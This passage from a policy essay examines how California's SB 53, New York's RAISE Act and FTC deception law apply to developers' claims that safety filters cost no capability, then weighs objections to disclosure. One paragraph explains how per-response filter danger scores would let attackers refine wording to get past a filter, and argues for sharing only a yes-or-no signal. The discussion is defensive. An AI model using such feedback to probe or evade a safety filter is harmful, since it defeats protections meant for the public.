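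California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must cover the model's languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report does not have to include how much the developer's safety measures reduce the model's capability.

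SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. The ban usually wouldn't cover a claim that a filter leaves programming ability unchanged. Retuning a filter may not require a new report either, because the reporting requirement applies when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and a filter is separate from the model.

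New York's RAISE Act adds little on this point. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final version to 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical transparency reports. The final version omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's financial regulator could still ask for more, because the act gives it broad rulemaking power, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Those rules would presumably have to serve the act's safety purpose.

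General consumer-protection law is a better fit for claims that a safety measure doesn't reduce capability. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Commission's long-standing policy requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before advertising them. A company that says tests prove its claim needs tests that do so. A developer that advertised "no loss of performance" after a test too small to detect a loss would be taking a legal risk.

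This law requires the company to have the evidence, but not to show it to customers or researchers. It is also stricter about specific claims than about vague praise, which it tends to treat as sales talk. "At most 2 points lower" is easier to challenge than "broadly comparable", so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to choose the less testable wording.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers have reasonable objections to some of this, and the most serious is that disclosure makes filters easier to defeat. Anthropic used a version of this argument for its hidden limit. If each response included the filter's danger score, an attacker could tell whether every small change of wording helped. A yes-or-no signal showing whether the filter triggered gives away much less, and no more than a refusal or a visible fallback already does. Trigger rates for broad subjects reveal almost nothing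 useful to an attacker. It therefore makes sense to publish the rates and the yes-or-no signal, and to keep the scores, the thresholds and the flagged requests private.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding test results than for withholding details of the training. A rival could train on a developer's published answers, but it could buy far more answers through the API, and a developer that is still worried can publish only the scores. For training details, SB 53 offers a useful model. It lets a developer redact trade secrets from its published documents if it keeps the full text for five years and describes and justifies each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. An auditor could then check the redacted parts.

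The cost depends on the test and on who has to run it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports an API bill of more than $10,000 for one private test of 55 games, or about $180 a game. At that price, the 773 items needed for a 2-point margin at 5% discordance would cost about $140,000 per model, or $280,000 for both. Few academics could pay that. But a developer that has published two scores has already paid for both runs, so releasing the per-item results would add little expense. For expensive tests it hasn't run, it can claim a wider margin or make no claim.

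Some developers might respond to strict rules by making no claims at all. Customers would then lose some information, though they learn little from an untested claim of no capability loss. Customers need trigger rates and response signals either way, so developers should have to disclose them even if they make no claim.
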